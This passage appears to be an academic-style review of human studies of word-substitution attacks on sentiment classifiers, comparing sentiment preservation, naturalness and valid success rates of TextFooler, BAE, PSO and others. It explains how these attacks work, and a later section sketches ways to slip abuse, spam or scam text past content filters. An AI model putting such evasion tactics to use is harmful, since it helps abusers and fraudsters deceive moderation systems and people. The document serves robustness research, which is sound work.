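TextFooler, PSO and BAE each changed only this one word. All three versions had a mean rating of 1.0, the lowest possible, so every reader chose "very negative". A reader who has just read that the film is a cure for insomnia will probably take "neatest" or "deepest" as sarcasm or a mistake. The sentence also says it "boggles the mind" that big stars took part, which a writer who admired the film would be unlikely to say.

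The versions with "neatest" and "deepest" got lower ratings than the original, but this doesn't show that those words made the review harsher, because only a few people rated each text and different people may have rated the different versions.

The participant who attacked this review changed seven words, including "boggles" to "amazes" and "sweet" to "delightful", but left the jokes about sleep intact. The classifier again switched its label to positive. The new label was plainly wrong in all four successful attacks, and in three of them changing a single word was enough to cause the error.

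### Other checks on IMDb reviews

Several papers that introduce attacks also tested whether readers could still identify the sentiment of altered IMDb reviews, and three of them included unaltered reviews as a baseline. The figures in the last column come from the earlier correction formula, assuming that any damage to a review reversed its sentiment.

| Check | Readers right on originals | Readers right on perturbed reviews | Estimated share reversed |
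|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Wattenhofer, geometry-inspired attack | 92% | 90% | 2% |
| *AdvExpander*, TextFooler | 88.0% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues, BERT-Attack | 91% | 85% | 7% |

Meng and Wattenhofer's geometry-inspired attack uses information from inside the classifier. It represents a review as a point in space, finds the nearest point at which the prediction would change, and picks the WordNet synonym that moves the review furthest in that direction. The attack replaced about 3% of the words in IMDb reviews, or roughly eight words in a review of average length (258 words). In one example, changing the "tedious" parts of a film to the "wordy" parts lowered the classifier's confidence in "negative" from 99% to 40%. The complaint is still clear, because the review also calls the film "very ordinary" and its writer is glad to have missed it in the cinema. The classifiers in this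 study were only 86–88% accurate, so the attack had plenty of real errors to find.

*AdvExpander* (2020) introduces an attack that inserts phrases into a text instead of replacing words, and compares it with TextFooler. Three workers judged each of 200 reviews, and the majority judgment was used. This is a useful check on TextFooler because the researchers had no stake in making it look good. For BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 original and 100 perturbed reviews in mixed order.

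With samples of this size, each of the three drops could be due to chance. Since all three results fell, the attacks probably reversed the sentiment of a few reviews, but there is no evidence that they did as much damage as people did in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 successful adversarial texts from the Genetic attack, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. This figure is often quoted, but it has no baseline. It is as high as readers scored on unaltered reviews in the other three checks, so the attack may have changed almost none of the answers. If the volunteers would have labelled every original correctly, it changed 7.7% of them.

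The experiments also limited reviews to 100 words, less than half the IMDb average. The attack changed 14.7% of the words on average, which would be about 15 substitutions in a 100-word review. Volunteers who compared each text with its original noticed the difference, giving an average rating of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The sentiment label evidently stayed the same even though readers could notice the changes.

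### How much length helps

Length could help a review keep its sentiment under attack in two ways. First, a long review repeats its verdict. If a reader goes by the majority of opinions in a text, reversing one opinion is enough to flip a snippet that contains only one, but a review with nine needs five reversals. Second, a long review gives the attack more words to try, and so more chances to find a change that misleads the classifier without altering the sentiment.

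The first explanation fits the "dullest movies" review well, but no study here isolates the effect of length. Comparing the same attacks across studies gives mixed evidence. BAE's match rate was 82% on the IMDb reviews and 55.4% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' test on short reviews, while PSO's rates were 82% and 63.5%. The two tests used different classifiers, readers and scoring rules, but those differences would have to be very large to explain BAE's 27-point gap.

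Length helped TextFooler little, if at all. Readers in *AdvExpander* scored four points lower on TextFooler's IMDb texts than on the originals, and the drop on short reviews was about three points. For BERT-Attack, the drop was six points on IMDb and almost 18 on short reviews. Length thus seems to help most when an attack often picks bad substitutes that would reverse the sentiment of a short review, because the rest of a longer review can make up for them.

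Three studies also tested shorter texts from other tasks, using the same attack as on IMDb:

| Attack | IMDb: originals → perturbed | Shorter texts: originals → perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry-inspired | 92% → 90% | News articles: 90% → 81% |
| TextFooler | 88% → 84% | Pairs of questions: 85% → 71.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 91% → 85% | Pairs of sentences: 90% → 70% |

The drop is always larger for the shorter texts, but the task changes along with the length. Readers of the question pairs had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer" can spoil that judgement, which doesn't involve sentiment. Li and colleagues also attribute their larger drop to the task, because the paired sentences share many words and changing those words makes the relation between them hard to judge. The share of words replaced differs too. The geometry-inspired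 attack changed about 15% of the words in news articles, five times the share in film reviews.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found that people, TextFooler and PSO tended to replace words near the beginning and end of a review, where reviewers often state their overall opinion. BAE and Genetic spread their changes evenly. The position of the changes did not by itself determine whether the sentiment was kept, since TextFooler had a higher match rate than BAE, Genetic and all the others.

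Researchers could test the effect of length directly by making one substitution, such as "dullest" to "neatest", and showing it to different readers in the full review, in half of it, or in the single sentence. Comparing the share of readers who still judged the text negative at each length would show how much the surrounding text contributes.

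## Whether altered reviews read as natural

A perturbed review can keep its sentiment and still look unnatural. In a test of nine attacks by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the perturbed texts, but only 21.43% of the unaltered ones. The difference was much smaller in another test on short reviews. The attacks that produce the most natural texts are not always the ones that preserve the sentiment.

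### Four ways to measure naturalness

Researchers can ask readers to rate how natural a text is, as Mozes and colleagues did on a five-point scale. A low rating doesn't show that an attack made a review unnatural, because unaltered reviews can also be badly written. Mozes and colleagues report that ratings of unaltered IMDb reviews varied widely. An altered review's rating therefore means little unless the original is rated too.

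Researchers can also ask readers more directly whether a person wrote the text or a computer altered it. This matters most when a text has to get past a suspicious reader, but the answer depends on what readers expect. Participants in an experiment know that some of the texts are altered and look for signs of it, which people browsing reviews at home usually don't do. Experiments may therefore overstate how often an altered review would raise suspicion in practice.

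Asking readers to pick out the altered words tests whether they suspect a text for the right reason. But a reader who marks every word will find all the altered ones, so the test needs to either limit the number of marks or count wrongly marked words in the score.

Asking readers about a text's grammar and clarity can help explain why it looks suspicious, but it can't replace asking them directly whether the text was altered. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but odd.

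All four measurements need unaltered reviews as a baseline. Morris and colleagues had ten judges guess whether each text was real or altered, and *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) reprints some of the votes. Half the judges thought a computer had altered a genuine snippet about a "formula family tearjerker" with a "heavy irish brogue". In another snippet, TextFooler changed "really rather special" to "really rather singular", and nine of the ten judges thought a person had written the altered version, the same number as for the original.

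### How often readers suspect alteration

The table shows the naturalness results from Dyrmishi and colleagues. Readers answered the questions about suspicion and clarity after seeing a text on its own. They looked for altered words in another set of texts, knowing how many to find. They then compared those texts with the originals and said whether the attack had introduced grammar errors.

| Attack | Texts suspected | Altered words found | Texts with new grammar errors | Clarity (1–4) |
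|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 46.5% | 46.3% | 34.5% | 3.06 |
| BAE | 50.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 39.4% | 16.4% | 2.88 |
| IGA | 59.1% | 57.8% | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 2.72 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 44.3% | 55.4% | 2.40 |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 65.9% | 43.9% | 2.71 |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 63.7% | 48.0% | 2.26 |
| PSO | 68.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% | 2.34 |
| All nine | 60.33% | 52.38% | 40.6% | 2.60 |
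| Unaltered texts | 21.43% | | | 3.44 |

Every attack raised readers' suspicion well above the baseline. FGA raised it least, but the comparison favors FGA and IGA. Suspicion rises with the share of words replaced, and these two attacks never replace more than 20% of the words, while many of the texts from the other seven attacks had more than that replaced.

The 60.33% includes texts that readers would have suspected anyway. Suppose that readers notice something wrong in a share $d$ of the perturbed texts and judge the rest as they would judge unaltered ones, which they suspect at the rate $b$. The share suspected is then $s = d + (1-d)\,b$, so

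$$d = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

With $s$ at 60.33% and $b$ at 21.43%, $d$ is about 50%. On this simple model, readers could tell that about half of the perturbed texts had been altered, and the other half passed as natural as often as ordinary reviews do. $d$ is about 32% for FGA and 60% for PSO.

Morris and colleagues report their real-or-altered test differently, as the share of all guesses that were correct. Judges were right 69.2% of the time on a mix of original snippets and snippets altered by TextFooler, where pure guessing would give 50%. (For a stricter variant of TextFooler they were right 58.8% of the time.) This looks higher than the 61.5% in the table, but the two numbers measure different things. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, the share of correct guesses is

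$$\frac{s + (1-b)}{2},$$

which for TextFooler's results in Dyrmishi and colleagues' test comes to 70%. The two studies therefore agree almost exactly.

### A graded scale gives a smaller difference

Tonni and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no question doesn't capture how unsure readers are. They had readers on Mechanical Turk score each film-review snippet from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it, with no alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The altered snippets came from TextFooler, BAE, the Genetic attack and an attack that introduces misspellings.

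Unaltered snippets had a mean score of 2.05 and altered ones 2.42, so readers on average leaned towards "unaltered" for both. The means for the Genetic attack (2.23) and TextFooler (2.24) were not significantly different from the mean for unaltered snippets, although the differences were close to significant. The misspelling attack scored 2.55 and BAE 2.68.

The share of suspected texts depends on where suspicion begins on this scale:

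| What counts as suspicion | Altered snippets | Unaltered snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 4 and 5 | 27% | 17% |
| Every score except 1 | 71% | 61% |

Tonni and colleagues call 27% "ridiculously low" and consider the looser cut-off closer to the 60.33% from Dyrmishi and colleagues. It is closer for the altered texts, but it also counts 61% of the unaltered texts as suspicious, nearly three times the rate in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. Altered and unaltered texts differ by ten points at either cut-off, compared with 39 points in the earlier study. With a ten-point difference, readers would correctly classify about 55% of an equal mix of altered and unaltered texts, which is not far above chance.

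The heavily altered texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' sample may explain part of this difference, but they can't explain all of it, because Morris and colleagues used TextFooler's ordinary output and their judges did much better than 55%. Different readers and instructions could also have contributed.

Four in five of the snippets Tonni and colleagues used were altered, but readers in their main survey didn't know this. In a smaller survey, they told readers that most of the sentences were altered. The mean score for altered snippets rose to 2.64, and the mean for unaltered ones rose to 2.42, which was the mean for altered snippets without the warning. So you can't tell from a score of 2.42 alone whether an attack has made a text less natural.

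A single reader's score for a single text is also unreliable. Three people scored each of 315 snippets, and all three chose the same score for only 43. Three colleagues of the researchers, all native speakers, disagreed slightly more than the crowdworkers did, so careless crowdworkers probably don't explain the disagreement. Readers disagreed most about the texts altered by BAE and least about the originals.

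BAE and TextFooler also rank in opposite order in the two studies. Participants found BAE's texts more suspicious than TextFooler's in Tonni and colleagues' survey, but less suspicious in Dyrmishi and colleagues' test. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why. Until the difference is explained, there are no good grounds for calling either attack more natural on short reviews.

### Finding the altered words

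Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people can detect almost half of the altered words, because readers marked 45.28% of them when they didn't know how many there were. But readers were asked to mark words only in texts they had already called computer-altered. If we count the altered words in unsuspected texts as missed, and assume that both groups of texts have equally many, readers found roughly 27%. Suspected texts probably have more altered words, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. The paper also doesn't report how many unaltered words readers marked by mistake.

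The version in which readers knew how many words had been altered is a fairer test, because they couldn't improve their score by marking more. They found 52.38% of the altered words. Marking words at random would have found about a quarter, judging by the shares of words replaced in this part of the test.

### Clarity and grammar

The less clear readers found a perturbed text, the more often they suspected it had been altered. They suspected 86.8% of the texts they rated "not clear", 75.7% of those rated "barely clear", 56.7% of those rated "almost clear" and 25.5% of those rated "very clear". The last figure is only four percentage points above the rate for unaltered texts. However, each reader rated clarity before answering the question about suspicion, and calling a text unclear may have made them more inclined to suspect it. Some of the association could also arise because texts with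 more altered words are both less clear and more suspicious.

Readers report grammar errors in perturbed texts far more often than software does. When readers compared a perturbed text with its original, they said that the attack had introduced errors in 40.6% of cases. LanguageTool, a program that checks texts against thousands of grammar rules, found errors in only 17.7% of the perturbed texts, even counting errors that were there before the attack. This is probably because readers count a badly chosen word as a grammar error. TextFooler changed "paper thin supporting characters" to "paper lean favours qualities", which most people would call wrong even if they couldn't name the rule. Judgments also varied with the readers' proficiency in English, with native speakers reporting new errors in 45.0% of cases and the least proficient group in 31.7%.

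Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar checkers cannot replace human judges, but Morris and colleagues prefer checkers because grammar is a matter of rules. Using LanguageTool, they found that TextFooler increased the number of errors in 28.3% of Rotten Tomatoes snippets, 52.8% of IMDb reviews and 61.2% of Yelp reviews. Across 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler or the Genetic attack, "a" before a plural noun (as in "a grates, lanky flick") rose from 20 cases to 294, and a wrong verb form after words like "can't" (as in "i can't compares") rose from 25 to 328. People seldom make these mistakes, so even one may reveal that a text has been altered.

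One of Dyrmishi and colleagues' grammar results may be reversed. They report that readers found errors more often in the perturbed texts they took for human work than in those they suspected, and conclude that grammar doesn't explain suspicion. But readers were asked whether the text "respects grammar rules", so "yes" means they found no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as finding errors, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct. The same mistake would explain why CLARE's texts appear to have the most errors when readers see them alone but the fewest when readers compare them with the originals. The published answers could settle this. The comparison of 40.6% with 17.7% comes from a different question, so this mistake wouldn't affect it.

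### Naturalness of full-length reviews

Mozes and colleagues had 120 readers who had not rated sentiment rate the naturalness of the IMDb reviews, then compared each altered review's rating with its original's. In the table, a positive drop means the altered review seemed less natural than its original. The last column covers all 170 altered reviews for each attacker, while the other columns cover only the altered reviews that kept their sentiment.

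| Attacker | Drop, successful attacks | Drop, failed attacks | Drop, all attacks | Words replaced, successful attacks | Reviews with more LanguageTool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 7.5% | 34.7% |
| Genetic | −0.16 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 6.9% | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 0.67 | 2.67 (one review) | 0.68 | 8.4% | 56.5% |
| BAE | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.89 | 4.0% | 92.4% |
| PSO | 0.17 | no failures | 0.17 | 5.4% | 22.4% |

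Among the successful attacks, TextFooler's reviews lost significantly more naturalness than those of Genetic and PSO. Reviews altered by people did not differ significantly from those of any algorithm, but fewer than 50 of the people's successful reviews had kept their sentiment, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Still, there is no sign that human writers have an advantage, which is surprising because one would expect people to know better than a program which words sound right. Genetic's reviews scored slightly higher than their originals, but the difference could easily be chance.

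Failed attacks by Genetic and BAE damaged naturalness more than successful ones. A failing attack keeps replacing words until it runs out of options. Genetic replaced 14.0% of the words in its failed attacks, about twice the share in its successful ones, and TextFooler replaced 40.3% in its only failure. Across all the reviews, naturalness correlated at −0.31 with the share of words replaced. That share explains only about a tenth of the variation in ratings, so the choice of words must matter too.

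Readers rated the original "dullest movies" review 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness, but their ratings of the altered versions differed widely. BAE replaced "dullest" with "liest", which isn't a word, yet its version still scored 3.7, perhaps because readers took "liest" for a typo. Genetic kept "dullest" but introduced the phrases "big naming stars" and "cinema i ve always observed", and its version scored 1.5.

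LanguageTool flagged an average of 10.8 errors in each unaltered review, so the increase in errors after an attack is more useful than the raw count. The five attackers rank in the same order by the share of reviews with more errors as by the average drop in naturalness over all attacks, with PSO best and BAE worst. Five attackers are too few to prove much, but a grammar checker may be useful for comparing attacks even if it misses many of the errors that readers notice.

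Mozes and colleagues analysed naturalness only for reviews that kept their sentiment, so their results describe the valid adversarial examples and not the attacks' whole output. This restriction excludes at least 42% of the successful reviews by people but only about 7% of TextFooler's. The excluded reviews may have read quite naturally, because a sentence can change "best" to "worst" and still be good English.

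### Natural texts with the wrong sentiment

An attack that produces more natural text than another can be worse at preserving the label. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' test, CLARE introduced grammar errors in 16.4% of texts, compared with 50.5% for TextFooler. Readers also had more trouble finding CLARE's altered words, rated its texts slightly clearer and suspected them slightly less often, though the difference in suspicion could be due to chance. But readers' labels matched the original on only 55.4% of CLARE's texts, compared with 85.9% of TextFooler's.

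The difference comes from where the two attacks get their words. CLARE's substitutes fit the sentence even when they contradict the original word, while TextFooler's are more likely to keep the reviewer's opinion but may sound out of place. For example, TextFooler changed one review's "noteworthy characters, delicious dialogue" to "prodigious roles, luscious dialogue". Six of ten judges suspected the altered snippet, but it is still enthusiastic praise.

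A researcher who chose between these attacks by naturalness alone would probably pick CLARE, and would then count many real changes of sentiment as classifier errors. The separate rates also aren't enough to calculate how many texts both keep their sentiment and read as natural. For TextFooler, 85.9% of answers matched the label and 38.5% expressed no suspicion, so the share with both results could be anywhere from 24% to 38.5%. For CLARE, the range is zero to 44%. Finding the exact shares requires counting how often the same reader gave both answers about the same text.

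### Whether an attack must go unnoticed

Many researchers say a change must be unnoticeable to count as an attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this necessary and explains that automatic measures stand in for human checks, which are slow and expensive. Tonni and colleagues separate this requirement from non-suspicion because a replaced word is always visible next to the original. Non-suspicion only requires that someone who sees the altered text alone doesn't suspect anything.

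Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject even this weaker requirement for many real attacks. Someone who posts abuse online wants to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't care whether the message looks tampered with. In their example, PWWS disguises an offensive sentence by changing "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which ruins the message. A real attacker can put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end, which looks ridiculous but keeps the message clear.

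Researchers disagree about which uses of altered texts allow them to read unnaturally. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, accepts obvious errors only in texts used to make a model more robust, and calls for practical attacks to be unnoticeable. Chen and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that keeping changes small is important for training data but secondary for attacks on real systems.

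Tonni and colleagues reply that some of these texts, such as fake reviews and phishing emails, also have to convince people, who may have learned to watch for bad English. In a blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi goes further and claims that real attackers aim for highly realistic text. In her example of a lottery scam, "You have win the lottery" might get past a filter but would make most people hesitate, while a fluent version could get past the filter and deceive people too.

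This is too strong as a general claim about attackers, because the person posting abuse is a real attacker too. But the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Chen and colleagues grant that spam and fake news work better when they look natural, and Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat. Morris and colleagues add that what looks suspicious depends on context, since a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

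Whether an altered review needs to read as natural therefore depends on who reads it. A forged review meant to win over customers has to look natural. If a company only counts positive and negative reviews by machine, an attacker can distort the count with reviews that look unnatural. A researcher testing a classifier has no reader to deceive, but naturalness still helps to show whether the classifier is likely to make the same error on reviews that people actually write. A natural style doesn't make up for a changed opinion in any of these cases. Chen and colleagues rank preserving the message as a top priority, alongside fooling the classifier.

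## How much attack success remains after the check

TextFooler fooled the classifier and preserved the sentiment for about 92% of IMDb reviews. Morris and colleagues tuned a stricter version of the attack until readers agreed on average that the altered reviews meant the same as the originals, and its success rate was about 14%.

### Valid success rate

The valid success rate combines the two rates that earlier sections treated separately:

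$$\text{valid success rate} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{match rate among successes}.$$

If an attack fools the classifier on 80 of 100 reviews, and readers still see the original sentiment in 75% of those 80, it has produced 60 valid adversarial examples, a valid success rate of 60%. The match rate (here 75%) must be measured only on successful attacks, because failed attacks usually preserve sentiment better and including them would make the result too high.

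Mozes and colleagues report both rates for their 170 IMDb reviews. In the last column of the table, tied ratings count as failures. This again assumes that the ties were spread evenly across the attackers.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Match rate among successes | Valid success rate | With ties as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 84% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 75% |
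| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 32% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 30% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 26% |

People fooled the classifier more often than BAE and Genetic did, but they have the lowest valid success rate. The differences among these three are small relative to the margin of error, which is seven points for a rate of about 30% on 170 reviews. People's valid success rate would fall to about 20% if 25 of their 83 successes ended in a tie, as in the earlier example.

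The valid success rate is a lower limit on the share of reviews for which a valid adversarial example exists, so a low rate doesn't mean that the classifier is robust. Most attacks stop at the first changed prediction, even if the last substitute reversed the sentiment, without testing whether a substitute that preserved it would also have worked. People achieved only 28% on these reviews, but TextFooler's 92% shows that the classifier had many more errors than they found.

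The same calculation works for the five attacks in *LBA*. All five have the same attack success rate, 93.6% on Rotten Tomatoes and 88.8% on IMDb, because they start from the same random replacements and then only try to improve the text. On Rotten Tomatoes, their valid success rates range from 59% for HLA to 66% for LBA. On IMDb, readers gave the original label to 90.6% of LBA's texts but only 64.4% of HLA's, so their valid success rates are 80% and 57%. The other three attacks reach 77–79% on IMDb.

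Long reviews generally keep their sentiment, but HLA's result on IMDb is an exception, evidently because HLA replaced so many words. It replaced 19.9% of them, or about 43 in an average review, while LBA replaced 3.9%.

### A stricter test of meaning

Morris and colleagues asked readers about meaning instead of sentiment. They showed the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked readers to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people judged each of 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset.

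Morris and colleagues chose this wording because earlier studies had often asked how similar two texts were. People tend to call long texts similar if only a few words differ, even when those words change the meaning. They proposed that a change preserves meaning if the average answer is at least 4 ("agree").

TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the Genetic attack averaged 2.70, so neither of the two attacks tested reached 4. In other studies, however, readers gave the original label to 86–92% of the Genetic attack's successful IMDb texts. Readers can therefore doubt that a changed review keeps its meaning while still being sure of its sentiment.

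Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler to measure how often the attack still succeeds when readers agree that the meaning is preserved. They set its thresholds with further surveys. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to choose a minimum word similarity of 0.90. They then ran the attack with five minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98 because readers agreed on average that those texts had kept their meaning. A grammar checker also rejected any substitute that introduced an error.

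The sentence threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's default of 0.878. It applies to scores from a BERT-based model trained to judge similarity, while TextFooler's scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, stricter attack | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, stricter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
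| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

(The 91.1% given earlier for TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes comes from another experiment in the same paper, which doesn't explain the difference.)

The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the stricter attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDb reviews, slightly more than ordinary TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar check. It succeeded on 74.6% of Yelp reviews. On long reviews, a high sentence-similarity threshold evidently does little to stop the attack without a word threshold.

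We can't conclude that 76 of every 87 successes on Rotten Tomatoes changed the meaning. TextFooler's score of 3.37 is an average, so some of its texts may well have scored above 4, and some of the stricter attack's texts may have scored below 4. The thresholds also remove acceptable substitutes, not only bad ones.

In ten randomly chosen attempts on Rotten Tomatoes snippets, shown in the paper's appendix, TextFooler succeeded nine times and the stricter attack once. Some of the successes that the stricter attack lost were clearly invalid. In one, TextFooler had changed "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", which turns praise into mockery. In another snippet, the reviewer tells people who dislike religious films to stay away, and otherwise calls the film "a passable date film". TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and the classifier's prediction went from 99% negative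 to 87% positive. Most readers would probably give both versions the same label, so this looks like a real classifier error that the stricter attack missed.

A check that looked only at meaning would count a third snippet as a valid adversarial example, even though the attack improved the classifier's prediction. In the snippet, missteps take an otherwise "fascinating, riveting story" and "send it down the path of the mundane". This reads as a complaint, but the appendix gives the classifier's original prediction as 99% positive. TextFooler changed "riveting" to "scintillating" and "send" to "dispatched", which hardly changed the meaning but moved the prediction to 51% negative.

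Combining two studies gives a label-based estimate for short reviews. If TextFooler succeeds on 86.6% of Rotten Tomatoes snippets, and readers give the original label to 85.9% of its texts, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' test, its valid success rate is about 74%. This is approximate because the studies used different classifiers and the second also covered other reviews, but it is about seven times the stricter attack's 10.6%.

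### Estimating validity from single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues concluded that even fewer attacks preserve meaning, with 96–99% of successful attacks on BERT failing to do so. They had people judge individual substitutions rather than whole altered texts, then used a formula to estimate how many attacks consist only of acceptable substitutions.

Hauser and colleagues showed people 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, each in a window of 11 words, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. The researchers averaged five people's ratings and took 5, or "somewhat agree", as the lowest reasonable standard.

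| Attack | Substitutions rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly less than TextFooler |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | below 2% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% |

If a share $q$ of an attack's substitutions is acceptable, and a share $p(i)$ of its successes changes exactly $i$ words, the estimate is

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

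For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so the formula gives a text with one change a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two changes and 1.4% with three. Most of the estimated 4% must therefore come from texts with only one or two changes.

The formula assumes that every substitution has the same chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. But some reviews probably have more words with good synonyms than others. Suppose that 44% of substitutions are acceptable in half the reviews and 4% in the other half. The average is still 24%, but the chance that three substitutions are all acceptable is now 4.3% instead of 1.4%. In general, if the chance varies between reviews and the formula is otherwise right, the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, where the substitutions in each review are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of attacks would be valid however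 many words they change.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but argue that it makes their estimate too high. One reason they give is that people are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable on its own. This is plausible, since small shifts in meaning can add up.

Their other reason is that most of the attacks choose the most similar word for the last substitution, so the last change tends to be milder than the earlier ones. This may weaken their argument, because in a text with only one change, that change is also the last and should be better than the average substitution. The formula would then underestimate validity for these texts, which contribute most of the valid attacks.

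The sample is also small for this calculation. With 24 acceptable substitutions out of 100, the 95% interval for $q$ is 17% to 33%, so the chance that a text with three changes is valid ranges from 0.5% to 3.7%. A figure like "96%" is therefore too precise, though the estimate does support the conclusion that few of these attacks preserve meaning by a strict standard.

The result is much weaker evidence about sentiment. Half the data consisted of news articles, and the rest were Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. More importantly, the formula rejects an attack if any one substitution fails. That is reasonable when testing whether meaning is preserved, but a review can contain one bad substitute and still express the same sentiment.

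Hauser and colleagues also object to the thresholds that Morris and colleagues chose. A threshold set at the point where readers agree on average discards every acceptable substitution below it. For example, if readers accept half of the word pairs with a similarity of 0.85, a minimum of 0.90 discards those acceptable pairs too. This partly explains the stricter attack's low success rates.

They tried milder thresholds themselves, using the corrected version of TextFooler's sentence check described earlier:

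| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Attack success, short Yelp reviews | Attack success, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 25.2% | 11.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 11.1% | 7.5% |

Ordinary TextFooler succeeded on 90.5% of the Yelp reviews and 85.0% of the news articles. The success rate falls so steeply as the thresholds rise that the choice of thresholds can produce almost any figure between 10% and 90%. Telling which figure is closest to the valid success rate requires readers' judgements of the resulting texts.

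### Did annotators reject 90% of adversarial examples?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used 14 attack methods to build a test set called AdvGLUE. The appendix to their paper, *Adversarial GLUE*, shows that human annotators never saw most of the automatic adversarial examples that were rejected. The claim that annotators found about 90% of the examples invalid is often repeated, including by You and Lowd in their introduction. It comes from the abstract of *Adversarial GLUE*, which says that around 90% either changed the original meaning or misled annotators.

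The automatically generated examples had to pass four filters:

1. An example made to fool one classifier also had to fool the other two. (The three were BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models.)
2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five annotators had to agree on a label.
4. That label had to be the original one.

Only the last two filters involve people. The table gives results for SST-2. Each of the first five columns is a percentage of all the examples the attack produced.

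| Attack | Didn't fool the other models | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept | Kept, of those annotators saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 58.9% | 14.7% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 35% |
| TextFooler | 63.6% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 37% |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 48% |
| CompAttack | 53.6% | 19.9% | 9.9% | 3.2% | 13.4% | 50% |
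| TextBugger | 64.9% | 22.4% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 78% |
| Average | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 47% |

(TextBugger introduces typos, and CompAttack combines typos with word substitutions.)

On average, the filters removed 89.6% of the examples, but annotators were responsible for only 12 of those percentage points. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be a valid adversarial example against BERT. Wang and colleagues removed such examples because they wanted a test set that would be hard for many models, not because the sentiment of the text had changed.

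Annotators still rejected 53% of the examples they did see, so the correction is not a defence of the attacks. They rejected 63% of TextFooler's examples, which looks worse than its results in other studies. The difference is partly due to requiring four matching answers out of five. Individual annotators were right on 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 sentences, so if their mistakes were independent, about 9% of unaltered sentences would also fail this test.

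The first filter, which kept only examples that changed all three classifiers' predictions, probably raised the share whose sentiment had really changed. A real reversal of sentiment should change all three predictions, while an attack that exploits a weakness of one classifier may not affect the others. Selecting for any changed prediction also favours real reversals. Annotators rejected 53% of the examples that passed the filter, but that rate may not hold for the other examples.

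The paper's "curated" attack success rates don't measure how often attacks succeed with valid examples, because annotators never saw some of the examples. TextFooler's rate on SST-2 falls from 95.4% to 9.0% after all four filters. The published figures show only that its valid success rate is between 9%, if every example that annotators didn't see was invalid, and about 80%, if all of them would have passed.

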